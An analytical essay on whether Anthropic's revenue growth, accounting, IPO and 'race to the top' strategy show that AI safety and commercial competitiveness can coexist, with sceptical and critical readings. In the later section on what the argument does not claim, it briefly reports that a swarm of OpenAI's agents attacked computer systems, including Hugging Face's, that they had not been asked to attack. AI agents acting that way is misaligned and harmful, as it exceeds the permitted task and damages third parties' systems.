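# Does Anthropic's commercial success show that AI safety and competitiveness can coexist?

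## The claim, the company and its revenue record

Anthropic is an American company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) and sells access to it, mainly through its Claude models. It is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. In November 2026, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history.

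The claim based on this record is that safety and competitiveness can coexist, because Anthropic has invested seriously in safety and has still become one of the two leading AI companies by revenue. The claim is also that Anthropic's success gives rivals a commercial reason to take similar precautions.

At its most modest, the claim is that at least one company has invested seriously in safety and still competed at the frontier. Sales figures can show whether Anthropic competed, but not whether its safety investment was serious or helped bring in the sales.

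### The founding

Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now president, left OpenAI with five colleagues. Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. A group led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn made the first large investment, $124 million, in May 2021. The investor-research site Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, describes the company's purpose as research into reliable and steerable AI systems.

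Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form that requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares, defines that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, helps choose the board.

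Anthropic still had large commercial ambitions. In December 2025 Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that its revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year, and it did so by the third quarter of 2026.

### What Anthropic sells, and to whom

Developers and businesses pay Anthropic for Claude by usage, at a price per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while individuals and office teams pay by subscription. Sacra lists usage prices ranging from $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Sonnet 5.5 to $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Individual subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month. In the first nine months of 2026, usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion.

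Much of the usage comes from agents, programs in which the model carries out long tasks on its own. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, reads a customer's software, edits the files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. One task can require many calls to the model, so a customer's bill can rise or fall steeply without a change in the number of people using it.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. According to Sacra's summary of the prospectus, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 30, 2026, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, including 250 that pay at least $10 million, and that the five largest account for a quarter of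 revenue.

### What "safety investment" covers

The phrase takes in several kinds of work, and they cost a company different things.

Alignment research is the study of how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to notice when they do not. It takes researchers' time and computing power that could otherwise go into stronger models. Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before and after release. Some testers come from outside the company, and Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators to work inside Anthropic and other AI companies. Huamani notes that one outside evaluator, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

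Misuse safeguards, such as filters on what a model will answer and the closing of accounts that break the rules, directly reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies or terms, according to Fried. Restraint in release means holding a model back, limiting who can use it or slowing its development. For example, Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, and as Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards and is available only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Policy work covers published commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties precautions to what its models can do, and public argument for regulation or an industry-wide slowdown.

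Any total for safety spending depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better product, so an accountant could book the work under either heading. Limiting or delaying a release may not appear as spending at all, since its cost is lost sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down to investors how willing it is to bear real costs for safety.

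### Run-rate revenue and recognised revenue

Most headlines about Anthropic's growth quote run-rate revenue, which scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year. Recognised revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a stated period. For a business growing this quickly, the two figures can differ by a factor of two.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplying monthly subscription fees by 12, and adding the results (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). On October 31, 2026, this gave about $81 billion. If the split between usage and subscriptions was the same as in the first nine months of the year, about $64 billion came from usage (13 times $4.9 billion) and $17 billion from subscriptions (12 times $1.4 billion). The $81 billion is therefore based on about $6.3 billion of sales in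 roughly a month.

The third-quarter accounts imply a lower annual figure. Anthropic recognised $16.956 billion in the three months to September 30, and four such quarters would make $67.8 billion. Actual sales over the twelve months to that date were about $35.3 billion. The run rate is still the best guide to the current pace of sales, but it is a poor guide to what the company has earned so far. One strong month inflates it, and Ehsan notes that no outside party has verified it and that it can include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules.

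The series below draws on several sources. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has collected Anthropic's announcements. In one from February 2026, the company put its run rate at $14 billion and said it had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, which implies a run rate below $1.4 billion in February 2025. The May 2026 figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the July 2026 figure from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The recognised revenue figures come from Anthropic's filings via Sacra, except that those for 2025 were derived by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

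| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source of run rate | Recognised revenue of the surrounding period | The same, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | under $1.4 billion | Willison | $1.2 billion (January–June 2025) | $2.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Sacra | $2.0 billion (October–December 2025) | $8.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Willison | $4.7 billion (January–March 2026) | $18.9 billion |
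| April 2026 | $30 billion | Willison | $11.6 billion (April–June 2026) | $46.2 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | Futurum Group | same quarter | |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | Morningstar | $17.0 billion (July–September 2026) | $67.8 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | about $71 billion | Ehsan | same quarter | |
| October 31, 2026 | about $81 billion | Ehsan | not yet reported | |

For most of this period, outsiders had only Anthropic's word for its run rate, and sceptics could reasonably question it. Once the company published quarterly figures, each quarter's annualised revenue was roughly in line with the run rates announced before and after it. The third-quarter figures are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), but there is little doubt that customers were paying these sums.

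Growth was uneven, though. The run rate rose from $65 billion in July to only about $71 billion at the end of September, then by $10 billion in October alone. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that recognised revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, and price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter total by about $600 million. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

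### How the same accounts show a profit and an enormous loss

In autumn 2026, some reports put Anthropic's losses at $80.7 billion or $104 billion, while others described the company as profitable. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) called profit "still elusive", while Mowshowitz, working from the same prospectus, wrote "Anthropic is profitable."

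Most of the gap comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion that will convert into a fixed number of shares. If the shares triple in value, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. Under Anthropic's accounting for its notes, the extra $2 billion counts as a loss, although no money has left the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, and the resulting rise in the value of its notes made the reported loss much larger.

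Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year to this revaluation. Over nine months, the charge for notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion net loss. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded its sales, was $1.26 billion. Other non-operating items made up the remaining $8.5 billion or so.

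Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to buying $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The third quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

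Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges and was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Excluding share-based pay makes any technology company look more profitable, since employees would otherwise want more cash. Cash flow is harder to inflate, and operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. None of these measures includes contracts that oblige Anthropic to pay for computing capacity in later years, which made up most of a disclosed $895 billion in November.

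### The listing of November 19, 2026

Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, NPR, 2026). The price was above the company's proposed range of $70 to $78. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion when its banks exercised their option on extra shares (*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, Inquisitr, 2026), so Anthropic holds the record only for the initial sum raised.

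The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. They opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), then fell back to close at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Huamani puts the company's value at that close at $1.75 trillion. Other published values are much lower because writers count different numbers of shares. Huamani's figure matches a fully diluted count, which includes shares promised, for instance to employees, but not yet issued. Ehsan's estimate before the listing counted only existing shares, which at $97 each would be worth nearly $1.3 trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI published a week after the listing, gives about $1.2 trillion. Even on the smaller count, investors were paying about 19 times annualised third-quarter revenue,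 so they were counting on years of further growth.

### Anthropic beside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes the figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter and notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

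Anthropic and OpenAI record some partner sales differently, which matters a good deal because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider kept $20, revenue would be $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's, but profit would be the same. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

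OpenAI's annualised revenue was reported as $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October. The larger figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
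| Annualised revenue in September, cloud sales counted in full | about $71 billion | about $70 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue, each by its own method | about $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

On the like-for-like measure, the two companies were almost level in September. Scaling up OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives about $14 billion, which cuts Anthropic's lead for the quarter from 70% to roughly 20%. The lead has probably widened since. Anthropic's run rate jumped in October, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

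Google is harder to compare. The closest figure is Google Cloud's growth, which Ehsan puts at 103%, but that division rents out computing power and storage as well as selling Google's Gemini models. It also sells Claude, so a dollar that a business spends on Claude through Google Cloud can count towards both companies' sales. Anthropic is also one of Google Cloud's large customers, and Google owns part of Anthropic.

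The available figures for business spending on AI, a narrower measure than revenue, are even rougher. Anthropic had 63% of its and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue as reported, or about 55% if cloud sales are counted the same way for both. Its share of the two companies' business customers is probably higher, because OpenAI's total includes a much larger consumer service. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra. Half of the 500 largest US companies by revenue pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Fried, but those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter.

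The companies rank differently by usage. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many different models, OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in one week of August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token counts don't measure revenue, because a cheap model can process far more tokens for the same money. Sacra adds that many companies buy from both suppliers and move work between them as new models come out.

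## Anthropic's argument that success and safety support each other

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He means that a company can show by example that responsible practices are workable, and that market-like pressures, such as competition for staff, will then push other companies to adopt them. He contrasts this with a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions for fear of losing to rivals that cut theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that the phrase means building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

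Sales matter to Anthropic's strategy because, although a university laboratory can show that a safeguard works, only a company competing with OpenAI and Google for customers can show that a business can afford the safeguard and survive.

### Three claims

The argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that at least one company has invested seriously in safety and still competed at the frontier. A single case establishes this claim, which would be true even if Anthropic's precautions had halved its sales.

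The demand claim is that safety helped cause Anthropic's commercial success. On this view, Anthropic earns a safety premium, meaning extra revenue, talent or goodwill that a developer gains because people see it as safer. Testing the claim would require comparing Anthropic's sales with what a less careful Anthropic would have sold.

The imitation claim is that Anthropic's success gives rivals a reason to adopt similar precautions. This can be true even if the demand claim is false, because rivals might copy a practice to attract researchers who value it, whatever customers think. The demand claim could also be true and the imitation claim false. If every buyer who cared about safety went to Anthropic, its rivals might compete for the remaining buyers on price and copy nothing.

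### How the argument developed

Anthropic's case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its early public account of its purpose, rested on research and hardly at all on sales. Anthropic held that safety researchers must work on frontier models because large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes suddenly, and because the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic concluded that the world needed an institution able to work with large models and willing to put safety first, and it planned to be one.

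In 2023, Anthropic only hinted at the other two claims. It suggested that if alignment research made models more valuable to people, other developers might invest more in safety. In notes on the 2023 statement, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic had left out everyone's incentives, and asked why other laboratories would take any notice of its published safety work. The objection was fair at the time, and much of what the Amodeis have argued since can be read as a reply.

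In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Dario Amodei gave an example to support the claim that other companies imitate Anthropic's safety practices. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and that the others "all followed suit" within a few months. He also called the years since he left OpenAI a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The comparison is a weak experiment because the two companies also differ in their products, investors and customers, and any of these could explain a difference in results.

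The argument that safety increases demand became more prominent as Anthropic gained business customers. In Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Dario Amodei describes finding "synergies" between safety work and models that would appeal to large companies, since businesses value trust and reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because it does what they ask. Amodei also argued that companies that depend on consumers' attention have an incentive to make products addictive, while companies that sell to businesses have incentives closer to their customers' interest in safety.

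Daniela Amodei made the strongest claim that businesses want safe models, in a Stanford business school interview (McDowell, 2026). She said businesses are rightly averse to risk, and none wants a model that hallucinates more or produces harmful answers. In her view, safety and commercial interest were "100% in alignment" until recently. But she added that models now improve so fast that the two sometimes conflict, because Anthropic needs longer to understand a model's risks than customers want to wait.

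The emphasis changes again in the two essays of autumn 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had set out to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", which is the existence claim. He also wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", which is the imitation claim. That aim relies on the demand claim too, because companies compete only over things that somebody rewards. In the November essay he again makes the existence and imitation claims, but he mentions customers only in passing and stresses revenue that Anthropic has given up. The Amodeis therefore press the demand claim most when they discuss customers, and least when Dario Amodei sets out the strategy as a whole.

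### How an example is supposed to spread

The simplest mechanism is publication. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, rivals can use it without paying to invent it. This lowers the safety tax, which is the compute, speed, capability or sales a developer loses by taking a precaution. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. He said Anthropic had paid for a team in this field for about four years with no commercial return and had published all of its work. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that simply makes models stronger, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

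Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. Training from human feedback, for example, made models both better behaved and much easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people still disagreed about whether it had been safety research. A published safety technique can therefore help a rival build a more attractive product as well as a safer one.

If publication works as Amodei hopes, rivals should be using Anthropic's techniques in the models they sell, and sooner than they would have developed equivalents themselves. Citations in research papers would not be enough to show this. Good ideas do move between these companies, in both directions. According to Kahn, Anthropic took some of the principles in Claude's constitution from rules that Google DeepMind had written for its own chatbot.

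Amodei describes one mechanism, recruitment, in the most detail. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Because this effect comes from many separate decisions that nobody coordinates, he compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it.

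This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and managers notice when they lose a candidate. But Amodei's evidence is his own impression of what happens inside other companies. New employees also have a reason to give their chief executive a flattering account of why they joined, and someone who chose Anthropic for the pay could still mention its safety record. To confirm the mechanism, one would want rivals' recruiters to report losing people over a particular practice, and then to see those rivals adopt it despite some disadvantage to themselves. Their interest in the practice would be weak evidence on its own.

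Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure, though Amodei says only that this happens "sometimes". A buyer picks Claude because it seems safer, then asks another supplier for the same assurance, which that supplier must provide or lose the sale. There is some evidence for the first step. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pressed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. For the second step, those customers would have to make the same demand of OpenAI or Google and have it met. One would also expect some buyers to choose Claude over a rival model that performed just as well, or to pay more for it.

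Buyers do not reward every kind of safety equally. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its data or invent figures, since the bank suffers when the model fails. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger making a biological weapon, because the harm would fall on the whole public. Such safeguards can even put customers off. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. So even if the demand claim is true of reliability and data security, it may be false of the precautions against catastrophe that led the founders to start the company.

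Journalists and the public might supply some of the missing pressure. Amodei hopes that publishing detailed analyses of risk will improve society's oversight of AI. If he is right, we should see reporters and officials compare other companies' reports with Anthropic's and embarrass those that publish less. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed, but counts the political influence that comes with commercial success among the best arguments for it. It also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

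The remaining mechanism is that revenue can pay for frontier models. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that the founders first measured the benefits of scale on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and that the industry was approaching models costing $10 billion. No charity or university could pay that much. If safety research needs frontier models, as Anthropic argued in 2023, then whoever does the research needs either the revenue to build them or access to someone else's.

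Revenue makes safety research possible, but managers still have to choose to fund it. One would expect Anthropic's safety work to grow with its sales, in both computing power and staff, and to produce findings that researchers could not have reached with smaller models. In September Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks, but he gave no figure. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives some reason for confidence, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic says can generally elect a majority of the directors, but neither arrangement sets an amount that the company must spend on safety.

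Amodei's own proposals also weaken the assumption that only a frontier developer can do this research. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. With such access, outsiders could do some of this research without owning a frontier company, though they would still need some company to build the models and let them in.

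### Why Amodei wants to lead

Amodei argues that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can "pull others upward with more force". His argument has some support. The best researchers tend to want to work on the strongest models, and large buyers compare every supplier with the market leader. Rivals are also more likely to copy a winner. If a company that is behind adopts a costly precaution, its competitors may blame the precaution for its position.

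Anthropic has given different answers about how much better the race to the top works when the company is at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of Anthropic's failings that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI drew up in October 2026. One item was the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that matter better, but maintained that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin reported him as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei made the weaker claim that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

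If Anthropic's influence on other companies merely weakens as it falls behind, it can give up a few months' lead to take a precaution and keep most of that influence. But if only the leading company has influence, any precaution that loses Anthropic the lead defeats its own purpose, and the strategy becomes hard to distinguish from simply racing.

Amodei's best example of rivals imitating Anthropic supports the milder version of the argument. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, when its sales were a fraction of OpenAI's. Kahn puts its staff at fewer than 200 late that year. If rivals did follow its lead, they followed a company that was well behind OpenAI in sales.

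Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A stronger model gives rivals a target and a reason to raise more money, and it may push them to release their own models sooner. Anthropic worried about this from the start. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The company was therefore more willing to release a model that was further from the front. In 2026 Amodei treats being in front as a source of influence for good. He writes that Anthropic has navigated the tension imperfectly but that its record "validates the overall strategy". He does not say how much acceleration would be too much, and without such a limit it is hard to see what record would have counted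 against the strategy.

### What the argument does not claim

Dario and Daniela Amodei both acknowledge that safety has commercial drawbacks. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Dario telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". His reply to Calvin listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. Daniela says customers are unhappy when Anthropic tells them to wait.

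The costs of Anthropic's precautions complicate the argument. They are the best sign that Anthropic is serious about safety, because a company that took only profitable precautions would look the same whether or not it cared. But the more a precaution costs, the less reason a rival has to copy it. The Amodeis can only partly answer this, by pointing to costs that fall once one company has paid to develop a technique, or to practices that attract recruits even though they lose sales. Some precautions will stay expensive for every company that adopts them, and rivals are least likely to copy those.

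Dario Amodei does not claim that market forces are enough. In the November essay he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and describes the race to the top as a way to counteract it. In September he gave two reasons for wanting more than leadership by example. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He concluded that the industry must practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up.

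Amodei still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI could not be built. He proposed three steps in September, and Anthropic could take only the first, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The second, common limits on the pace of progress, needs agreement among companies, and some of these limits would be legally difficult without government support. The third needs agreement among governments. In November he added an outline for legislation. The race to the top itself gives him a reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a company that slows down alone loses some of the lead that, on his account, gives it much of its influence.

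## Two readings that dispute the argument

Opponents of Amodei's argument make two objections. Sceptics accept Anthropic's sales figures but think they provide little evidence about safety. Critics think Anthropic's success has done harm because it drew more money into AI development, sped it up, and left the company with investors and obligations that only growth can satisfy. Some people make both objections, but a sceptic may think Anthropic has done good on the whole, and a critic may agree with Amodei that safety helps to sell Claude.

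### Why the success may prove little about safety

People use Anthropic as the example because it succeeded, which is a poor way to choose a test case. Anyone who studies only a successful company will find a habit that seems to explain its success, and may not notice the failed companies that had the same habit. A fairer test would look at what became of every AI company that began with serious safety aims.

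OpenAI and DeepMind are two other cases. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit board still controlled its business when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days with the support of Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought, once hoped for some independence from its owner, but Google has since absorbed it fully. Three cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and both laboratories still do safety research. Even so, keeping safety arrangements intact through commercial success looks harder when all three cases are counted.

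Anthropic's growth has other plausible causes. It launched a coding agent early, its cloud partners offered Claude to their own customers, and its models ranked at the top of most independent benchmarks in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company with no special interest in safety might have done very well with the same advantages.

A company's success supports an explanation only to the extent that the success would have been less likely if the explanation were false. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that safety helps a company win business and that it makes no difference. Suppose also, for illustration, that a company like Anthropic had a 30% chance of reaching the top if safety helped and a 20% chance if it did not. Seeing Anthropic at the top should then raise that person's confidence that safety helps from 50% to 60%. Raising it much further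 would require showing that Anthropic would probably have failed without its reputation for safety.

Axios comes closest to arguing this. It says that Anthropic's caution and refusal to compromise had isolated the company, but concludes that the same qualities helped establish its lead. Its evidence is that businesses kept paying premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. Those customers evidently found the restrictions bearable, but that may be because they were buying some of the best models available.

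Revenue figures cannot show whether Anthropic's precautions help or hurt its sales, because nobody can observe the same company without them. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is consistent with a safety tax, in which precautions cost it a fifth of potential sales of about $21 billion. The figure is equally consistent with a safety premium, in which a reputation for safety added a fifth to sales that would otherwise have been about $14 billion.

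Sceptics also argue that Anthropic's precautions may have done little harm to its business so far. Daniela Amodei has said that safety and commercial interest were fully aligned until recently. If so, Anthropic's record shows that a company can succeed while taking precautions that barely hurt its business, which few people ever disputed. The harder test would be a precaution that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier.

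Some people close to the company share this doubt. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, in November 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he lists useful things that an AI company could do, such as sharing alignment research and advocating the right regulations, but says he is wary of any hope that relies on Anthropic doing them at "significant (and especially: crippling) costs to its commercial success". Dario Amodei responds to such doubts by saying that several of Anthropic's decisions have already been expensive.

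Even an expensive decision can have more than one motive. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* (June 2026) discusses Anthropic's limits on access to its Mythos model. It quotes a social media user who remarked that sincere safety measures often look just like measures to entrench one's own power. A company may withhold its best model from the public to protect people or to keep an advantage. Transformer concludes that people should worry less about Anthropic's motives and more about who gets to decide.

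When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it offered Dario Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that Amodei could not have given up more to show his credibility, since OpenAI was then far ahead. His refusal is good evidence that he did not simply want the biggest job in the industry, but weaker evidence that safety motivated him, because a founder may also prefer his own company for its culture, its prospects or his control over it.

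Despite these objections, the claim that safety and competitiveness can coexist holds in a weak form. Anthropic spent something on safety and still reached the top of the industry, so such spending does not always make a company fail. Whether its success also shows that a company can give up a lot for safety and still lead depends on how much Anthropic gave up.

Neither the demand claim nor the imitation claim follows from the revenue. Dubach observes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But he notes that all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have arrived at similar documents anyway. Amodei replies that Anthropic published first and the others followed within months. That order would be expected under either account, so it is not enough to show which is correct.

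### More money and more speed

Critics argue that Anthropic's revenue speeds up the whole industry. Its rapid growth shows investors that frontier AI can make money, so they lend to or invest more in other AI companies too. Rivals must answer its releases with their own or lose customers. All of them then have less time to understand one generation of models before they build the next. On this argument, a careful company can do net harm if the damage from hurrying its rivals outweighs the benefit of its own caution, a possibility that theorists have also studied in formal models of racing.

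In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He describes the present arrangement, in which a few companies compete without restraint for market share and investors' cash, as a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he adds that Anthropic, whose chief executive issues these warnings, is "currently winning that AI race". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

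The listing is weak evidence for that conclusion, because someone who accepted Amodei's strategy and was terrified of AI would still want to raise the money. Karpf and Amodei therefore disagree more about whether Amodei's theory is true than about whether he is sincere.

The main reply to the charge that Anthropic has accelerated AI is that much of the money and effort would have gone into AI anyway. Venture investors might have backed another start-up with less interest in safety, and Google and Amazon might have spent their billions on their own models. To the extent that this is right, Anthropic has redirected resources more than it has added them. The reply works less well for revenue than for investment, because Anthropic's customers are paying for work that Claude does. If Claude had arrived a year later, some of that spending might not have happened until then.

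Carlsmith offers the most careful version of the reply. He compares today's industry with an imagined one that lacks Anthropic, and says "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case." He thinks the good that the company is unusually likely to do outweighs its part in speeding up the race. But he also gives reasons to distrust the comparison. It depends on guessing what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety. If those people worked across governments, non-profits and rival companies instead, the world without Anthropic might be better than he supposes.

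Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, which is some reason to read him cautiously, but he did not flatter the company. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and says no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else may build it anyway.

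That justification holds only if the others would press on whatever Anthropic did. Some surely would. But if OpenAI and Google are hurrying partly because Anthropic is taking their customers, then Anthropic is helping to create the competition it cites as its justification. Amodei concedes part of this when he says that being ahead accelerates the field. He and his critics disagree about how large the effect is, and nobody has a good measurement of it.

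### Why a frontier company may have to keep growing

Some critics think that Anthropic's intentions hardly matter, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. They argue that frontier models need vast computing power, which only the largest technology companies and investors can pay for, and that these backers must justify the expense to their own shareholders. A backer would be foolish to spend billions on a developer that might withhold its model for the public's sake when a less scrupulous one would sell it. On this view, a company that puts safety above profit loses its funding, then its computing power and finally its place at the frontier.

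If this is right, a company's safety arrangements survive only until they start to cost it money. A public benefit charter, a trust that appoints directors or a published safety policy can last for years because it has not yet blocked a profitable decision. The critics' favourite example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but Microsoft could offer to hire him and most of his staff. They conclude that outsiders should treat a safety-minded AI company as an ordinary corporation and its policy work as ordinary lobbying.

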